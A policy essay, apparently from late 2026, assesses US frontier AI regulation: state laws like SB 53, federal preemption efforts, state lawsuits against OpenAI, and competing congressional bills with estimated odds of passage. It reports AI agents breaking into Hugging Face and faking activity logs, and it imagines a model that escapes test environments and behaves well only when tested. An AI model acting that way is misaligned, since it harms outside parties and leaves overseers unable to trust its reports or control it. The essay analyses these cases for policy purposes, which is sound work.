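Before 2026, a company could ignore its own safety framework without breaking any AI-specific law. Now a large developer can be fined for ignoring its published framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. For instance, SB 53 could not have stopped Anthropic from giving up its pledge to pause development, because the law enforces a company's current promises but does not require the company to keep making them.

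The first prominent accusation came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous. The dispute exposed a weakness in the law, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

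It also took an outside group to raise the issue. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". No penalty under the act has become public.

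Outsiders cannot count the incident reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's emergency office does not have to start publishing anonymized annual summaries until 2027, according to the text of the statute on CounselStack. Confidentiality is sensible when a report describes a security hole that others could exploit, but the state could publish the number of reports each month without revealing such details.

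The best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, apparently did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told legislators on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold".

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain how this could happen. All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, and most of the definition requires at least a bodily injury. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and the incident shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena expect the last condition to be the hardest to meet.

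They were writing in July, and Snow's testimony also came before METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. The investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI. The company could still reply that nobody was hurt and that the breach did not show a greater risk of mass casualties. Officials would need details of the incident to judge that argument, but they are entitled to them only if the incident already meets the current definition.

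Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. Wiener believes S.B. 1047 would have covered it, plausibly, but audits might not have prevented it, since OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs and failed to grasp their importance. OpenAI, which had opposed S.B. 1047, asked California in August to toughen S.B. 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

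The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) makes the best case for patience. It argues that SB 53 eases the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long by requiring companies to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules. It presents the law as a first step and says California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents.

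That is a good reason to have passed SB 53, but the "verify" half is mostly missing so far. California learned about the year's most important incident from the companies' public statements, like everyone else. Much now depends on choices the Carnegie report says California still has to make, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

### Washington tries to override the states

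The first attempt to stop state AI laws came before any of these three had taken effect. In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium into its budget bill, which would have kept states from enforcing most laws restricting AI. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal broadband money because Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters. Opponents ranged from Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, to Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. A group of 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, also asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

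Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but the compromise fell apart and the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who wanted preemption joined the majority once they had clearly lost. Their allies tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill and failed.

Trump then signed his executive order on December 11, 2025. It created a task force to sue states and required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose their remaining money from a federal broadband program, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025). ZwillGen (2025) notes that state laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress blocks them.

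The order named only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later, objecting that the law made an exception for algorithms meant to increase diversity. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

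Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The repeal gave the administration what it wanted without a court ruling that would bind other states. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, months before Trump's order, because they could not agree on how to fix it.

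The administration did worse in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that create fake nude images of people. xAI sued in July 2026, and the Justice Department filed a statement in the case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

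Neither case concerns a frontier safety law. The most promising challenge to SB 53 would probably rest on the First Amendment, because the act makes companies publish statements. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated content such as hate speech. California could answer that a safety framework describes a product's hazards, which governments have long required companies to disclose, and not the company's opinions on a political controversy.

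The threat to withhold money has affected legislators more than the lawsuits have. It applies to $21 billion in broadband funds, but NTIA, the agency in charge, missed its March deadline for explaining which states might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). NTIA had still not published the guidance in late June (Community Networks, *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'*, 2026).

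The uncertainty may have made the threat more effective, because legislators could not tell which bills were safe. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that some Missouri lawmakers hesitated over an AI bill for fear of losing $900 million. Louisiana's AI bills stalled after the White House threatened the state's broadband funding, according to *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). But Illinois passed SB 315, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

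Congress has also become less eager to override state laws. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have blocked those on model development for three years. The three main frontier AI bills of early December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

### Suing after the harm

States can also use much older laws. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and exposing children to harm. All but Arizona's attorney general are Republicans, so Trump's opposition to robust regulation has not stopped officials in his own party from suing an AI company.

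The states mainly argue that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Arizona also accuses the company of failing to secure its test environments and hiding the resulting break-ins from consumers. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design. The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Florida, which sued in June, has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models.

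Such an order would be a much stronger constraint than a fine under SB 53, but it would be hard to win. To prove deception, a state must show that OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. That standard suits a claim about a chatbot's safety for teenagers better than a claim about how the company isolated an unreleased model. OpenAI would also argue that one state's judge should not control research carried out in another state. Basing liability on marketing also gives companies a reason to promise less.

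The class action over the Hugging Face breach raises a different difficulty. California's computer-fraud law lets people sue for damage or loss if someone knowingly entered a computer system without permission. OpenAI can argue that it did not know what its agents were doing. The statute holds parents responsible when their children hack into computers, but it has no equivalent for AI agents.

Another California law, in force since January 2026, does help plaintiffs by barring companies from using the defense that their AI acted autonomously, but plaintiffs still have to prove everything else. A negligence claim would avoid the question of knowledge, but California courts generally reject such claims when a stranger's carelessness has caused only financial loss. These cases could take years, and a settlement might leave the main question unanswered.

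### One national rule or several state ones?

Companies complain most about the cost of following different rules in every state. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. But few dealt with frontier models, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours to meet New York's requirement will usually meet California's too. OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

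A better objection is that state laws can be undemocratic, since voters in Ohio cannot remove a New York legislator whose law affects the products they use. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so three states may end up setting policy for the other 47. Two Republican members of Congress complained that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator".

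Expertise is the strongest argument for a federal rule. States have no equivalent of the National Security Agency, and Arnold and Llerena note that states often lack the resources and political legitimacy to deal with national security. Some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' in-house models, so an Illinois agency could hold a warning that never reaches the federal officials who could act on it. States and AI companies also draw on the same experts. Of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's emergency office and another has joined Anthropic, while one of the paper's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

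The states' best argument is that they have passed laws. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing S.B. 1047, and Khanna said it was better to regulate AI federally. He may be right, but Congress still had not done so two years after the veto. States can also test ideas on a small scale. Congress can copy the Illinois audits if they uncover serious problems, or leave them out of a national law if they prove expensive and useless.

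A good federal law would be better than three state laws, especially if state attorneys general could help enforce it. But overriding the state laws before such a law is working would be a mistake, because it would save a few very large companies a modest amount of paperwork while removing the only general AI safety duties that American law places on them.

### State law on the six tests

The ratings cover the three frontier laws together, including the two that have probably not yet taken effect.

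| Test | How state law does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The duties are binding, but the fines are small and no state can block a release. | Partial |
| Coverage | The laws reach the largest developers but miss capable models trained with less computing power. | Partial |
| Information | Companies must publish frameworks, but the definition of a reportable incident is very narrow. Only Illinois requires audits. | Partial |
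| Expertise and money | No state has a technical staff comparable even to CAISI's. | Fail |
| Speed | States legislate faster than Congress, but California needs a new statute to change its thresholds. | Partial |
| Independence | The president cannot fire a state attorney general, although Congress could override the laws. | Pass |

State law improves on the White House's arrangements most clearly in its independence. That independence would be valuable if the states had more power, and they could easily gain some. California could require a report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt, and it could set fines as a percentage of revenue. At 1%, Alphabet's maximum fine would rise from $1 million to about $4 billion.

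For now, the legislators who wrote these laws can only ask the leading AI companies to agree on a safety pact, because the laws give no official the power to order one. Wiener and Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law, joined an Illinois legislator in making that request on September 4, 2026, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

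## Will Congress pass a binding law, and would the current bills be enough?

State legislators cannot order an AI company to hold back a model, but Congress could give a federal official that power. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the frontier safety bills became law, though the leading proposals were much stronger in December than in June.

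### From June to December

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, according to LawAI, a legal research group. On June 4 they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law, but the center's security guidelines would have been voluntary, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

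The draft improved on the state laws in one way. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an incident could count as critical even if it harmed nobody, so companies might have had to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face. But the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan shortened the text and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart". The bill would have required developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish reports and disclose incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have needed a published safety framework and an annual independent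 audit. The bill would have given the government an emergency power over dangerous models and barred states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The Hugging Face breach led to more proposals. On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, announced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on isolating models to the FRONTIER Act and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena,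 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, so a developer could be liable for carelessness that no specific rule prohibits.

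Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal meanwhile pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, Solender reports. A bill they introduced in 2025 would have kept an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria, with the Energy Department running the tests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Choosing that department has some merit because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to secret testing, while the Commerce Department's job includes promoting American business.

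Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a kill-switch bill. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In mid-September, senators said that none of the bills from Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

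Anthropic also wrote a bill, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

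David Sacks had the opposite complaint. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said the draft's threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. Both critics could be right, because a law can cover many companies and still do little to restrain the most dangerous ones.

Democrats won both houses in November, and three bills soon became the leading proposals. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Two House Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and later a discussion draft. The table relies mainly on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

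| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
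| Power to block a release | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by order of the commerce secretary |
| Binding safety standards | None | Every advanced model needs approval before release | The government sets standards that models must meet |
| Liability | No new rule reported | No new rule reported | Developers pay for unintended actions their models take against others |
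| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start date | The July version allowed 180 days to write the rules | No long delay reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

The biggest political change in the table is on state laws. Trahan had accepted a three-year override in June, but by December none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. That pleased safety groups, but many Republicans wanted state laws overridden in exchange for federal rules. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.

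### One dangerous model under each bill

Suppose a developer called Cedar trains a model named Heron that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Heron also tends to break out of its test environment when a task is hard. Cedar's own tests are shallow and miss both problems. The company plans to use Heron in-house for two months and then sell it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verifier would probably be the first outsider with a chance to discover the danger. If audits were annual, as in the July version, Heron might already be on sale by the time of the audit. The bill has no binding safety standards, so a verifier might confirm that Cedar had followed its own procedures without deciding whether Heron was safe. The regulator could block the model, but someone would first have to bring the regulator evidence. A worried employee might do so, although the July version gave whistleblowers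 no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

Under the MONITOR Act, Cedar could not sell Heron until the government approved it. A verifier would test the model, and officials could refuse approval if they learned that it helped with pathogens. They might also be able to refuse if Cedar supplied too little evidence, as Frances Kelsey did when she reviewed thalidomide. But approval is a condition of release, so it would probably come too late to stop Heron from breaking into another company's computers during its two months of in-house use.

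The SAFE AI Act could stop Heron earliest, because government evaluators inside Cedar would test it before the company used it even internally. If Heron failed to meet the government's standards, the commerce secretary could block it even if it hadn't yet hurt anyone. If Heron did attack another company, Cedar would be liable even if it never intended the attack. That would remove the main difficulty in the class action over the Hugging Face breach, which is proving what OpenAI knew.

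If Heron recognized the tests and behaved well during them, it could pass under all three bills. Government evaluators would at least not be paid by Cedar, but they would be expensive. Ten evaluators, at $350,000 each, for each of the five largest developers would cost $17.5 million a year, more than CAISI's current appropriation of $10 million.

### Limiting how fast AI improves

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill that would let officials slow AI development itself, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the bill, CAISI could make a company set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of research, which would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. Supporters worry that AI systems could build better AI systems so quickly that people could no longer check the results.

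A limit on capabilities might allow the length of task that a company's models can complete to grow at most fourfold in a year. METR's latest estimate of the trend is about tenfold a year. A limit on inputs might cap the computing power that a company uses for research experiments.

A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips, but researchers learn to get more out of the same chips. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and a developer close to the limit would have little reason to test thoroughly.

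Some people inside the industry support slower development. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which responds to their statement, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do AI research. The employees asked for international action, so they do not necessarily support a limit that applies only to American companies.

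Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that such a limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies train models partly on the output of American ones and would have less advanced technology to steal. This is probably right, but Chinese developers also make their own discoveries, so the American lead would still shrink. The power would be easier to defend if CAISI used it only after finding specific evidence of danger, or if China accepted a similar limit.

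### Eighteen months of waiting

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it on July 20, 2027, those measures would begin on January 20, 2029, the day his successor takes office. If he signed it later, nearly all the enforcement would be left to the next president.

Until then, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders. Jacobs has said these would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But officials would still depend on companies to volunteer information about such dangers, because the mandatory tests most likely to reveal them would not have started.

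The delay would give CAISI the time it needs to hire evaluators and write standards. The July FRONTIER Act had the opposite weakness of allowing too little time. It gave a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write the rules but created the office in a single line of its definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

Congress could shorten the wait by starting the simplest duties first. Within 90 days, companies could start reporting break-ins and giving officials access to their models, because neither duty requires a finished safety standard. Binding standards could follow once CAISI had the staff to write them.

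### Objections and replies

Companies worry about costs and about having to follow both state and federal laws. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the July FRONTIER Act because it offered uniform standards instead of a patchwork, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The new bills do not offer that benefit. Congress could partly address companies' concerns by letting one federal report satisfy any state that asks for the same information, while leaving states free to demand more.

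Sacks's concern about startups is easier to answer. Under the July bill, the heavier duties depended on computing power and on how much a developer spent on AI, so a small company would not face them just because computing had become cheap. Sponsors of the newer bills could do the same, though they would need a separate test for small developers with unusually dangerous models.

Liability is a harder problem because a company could follow every government standard and still have to pay for harm its model caused. That may seem unfair, but the victim would have had even less chance to prevent the harm. Congress could keep liability but reduce punitive damages for developers that met the standards.

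The main civil-liberties objection is that a government able to block a dangerous model could also block one whose answers it dislikes. The Trump administration already requires the language models it buys to be free of what it considers ideological bias. Licensing also resembles requiring permission to publish, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Evaluators working inside AI companies might also see customers' private conversations.

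Congress can address much of this by limiting the grounds for blocking a model to listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and by letting developers appeal quickly to a court. It could also bar evaluators from seeing customer records without a warrant. These protections matter most for the MONITOR Act, which would let officials delay a model simply by withholding approval. The current informal system gives companies and their users even less protection.

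Safety advocates want the government to have more power. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent Senate leaders three minimum demands: safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included Demand Progress Action, which also campaigns against government surveillance, and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first demand because it has no binding federal standards. If officials need evidence before they can write good standards, as the bill's defenders can argue, that is a better reason to phase standards in than to leave them out.

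### Would the strongest bill be enough?

The ratings below assume that Congress passes the SAFE AI Act as drafted and that the 18 months are over.

| Test | How the SAFE AI Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The commerce secretary can block a model, and violators face civil penalties. | Pass |
| Coverage | The act reaches models that companies use in-house, but it cannot recall open-weight models or easily restrain foreign developers. | Partial |
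| Information | Government evaluators work inside the companies. | Pass |
| Expertise and money | Congress would have to fund the evaluators every year, and no test can reliably detect hidden aims. | Partial |
| Speed | Officials can issue emergency orders and set new limits without a new statute. | Pass |
| Independence | The president can dismiss the commerce secretary. | Fail |

The act would be a much stronger constraint than any American law now in force, but Trump, or a successor who shared his views, could decline to use it. CAISI staff had already begun reporting informally to a White House office by November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

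The provisions on liability and state authority would partly make up for this, because the president cannot tell a court to dismiss a victim's lawsuit and cannot stop California from enforcing a tougher law. If the sponsors have to give something up to win votes, they should therefore hesitate to trade away either one, even to keep a stronger federal licensing power.

### The votes

All three bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Ted Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee, where he has pushed for light regulation.

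Democratic committee chairs will also be able to issue subpoenas without the president's consent. They could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study or the August framework that the White House has not published. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings.

Committees may still fight over the bills. The House sent the July FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The SAFE AI Act also deals with liability, which the Judiciary Committee usually handles. Each extra committee can delay or rewrite a bill. But a united Democratic majority could probably pass one through the House without Republican votes.

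Passing a bill is harder in the Senate because ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. If Democrats held 54 seats, they would need six Republican votes. Hawley and Kennedy are obvious prospects, but each has his own bill. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A gain of 40 seats would give Democrats about 255 in the House, so they would need about 35 Republicans. With 54 seats in the Senate, they would need 13 Republicans there. Congress has overridden only about 7% of regular vetoes. It overrode Trump once in his first term, on the annual defense bill in January 2021.

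The defense bill may be the best route for AI legislation. Congress passes one every year, and a president who vetoes it can look careless about the armed forces. Sponsors could attach a short AI bill to it, although negotiators often remove controversial additions, as they did in 2025 with a proposal to override state AI laws.

A deal with Trump is more likely than a veto override. Trump and the companies that signed the September pact have sounded open to some rules. Trump might sign a bill that made the pact's audits mandatory if it also preempted some state laws. Democrats would have to decide whether a weaker national law was better than none. The deal would be a bad one if it removed stronger state duties without giving a federal official the power to block a model.

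The 2028 election could help or hurt the chances of a binding law. In essays for the news site Transformer, Trahan argues that Democrats cannot wait until then to deliver safeguards, while Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants his party to offer safeguards that still let America move fast. But some Democrats may prefer to campaign on Trump's refusal to act, and Congress passes fewer difficult laws during a presidential campaign. The best opportunity to pass a law is probably between early 2027 and the spring of 2028.

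### How likely is a law?

Published forecasts have become more hopeful about federal legislation. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the June draft was unlikely to leave committee or pass the House. After the midterms, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to continue to vary but thinks the election could bring a federal standard.

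The percentages below are rough judgements, not published forecasts. Each assumes the bill has cleared the previous step. The first column covers any law that at least requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and submit to audits. The second covers only laws that also let officials block a model.

| Step, by January 3, 2029 | At least disclosure and audits | Power to block a model |
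|---|---|---|
| The House passes a bill | 95% | 85% |
| The Senate finds 60 votes | 60% | 40% |
| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides him | 65% | 40% |
| It becomes law | 37% | 14% |

Most of the doubt is about the Senate and the president. Someone who thought Trump would accept almost any bill with enough Republican support could reasonably double the 14% estimate.

These chances could change quickly, as they did for accounting reform in 2002. The energy company Enron had gone bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, wrote a bill to make auditors more independent and set up a board to oversee them, but President George W. Bush preferred milder rules. Sarbanes got his bill through committee on June 18, 2002. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. The Senate passed the bill 97–0 in July, and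 Bush signed the final version 35 days after WorldCom's admission.

A disaster does not always produce a law. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the House passed a bill to tighten offshore drilling rules, but the Senate never voted on it. Oil drilling supported jobs in several states whose senators opposed new limits, while few people wanted to defend accounting fraud. AI companies now matter to the stock market and to towns with data centers, so their position is more like the oil industry's.

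The events of 2026 have changed what members of Congress propose more than how they vote. Trahan decided to work with Obernolte because of Mythos, and the Hugging Face breach led to the kill-switch bill within two days, but neither event produced a floor vote on a frontier safety law. An AI accident that killed people would probably have a greater effect. If it raised the three chances in the second column to 95%, 75% and 70%, the chance of a law with the power to block models would rise from 14% to about 50%. Sponsors can prepare by getting a carefully written bill through committee before such an accident, as Sarbanes did. Otherwise Congress may have to write one in a few weeks, relying for most of the expertise on the companies it means to regulate.
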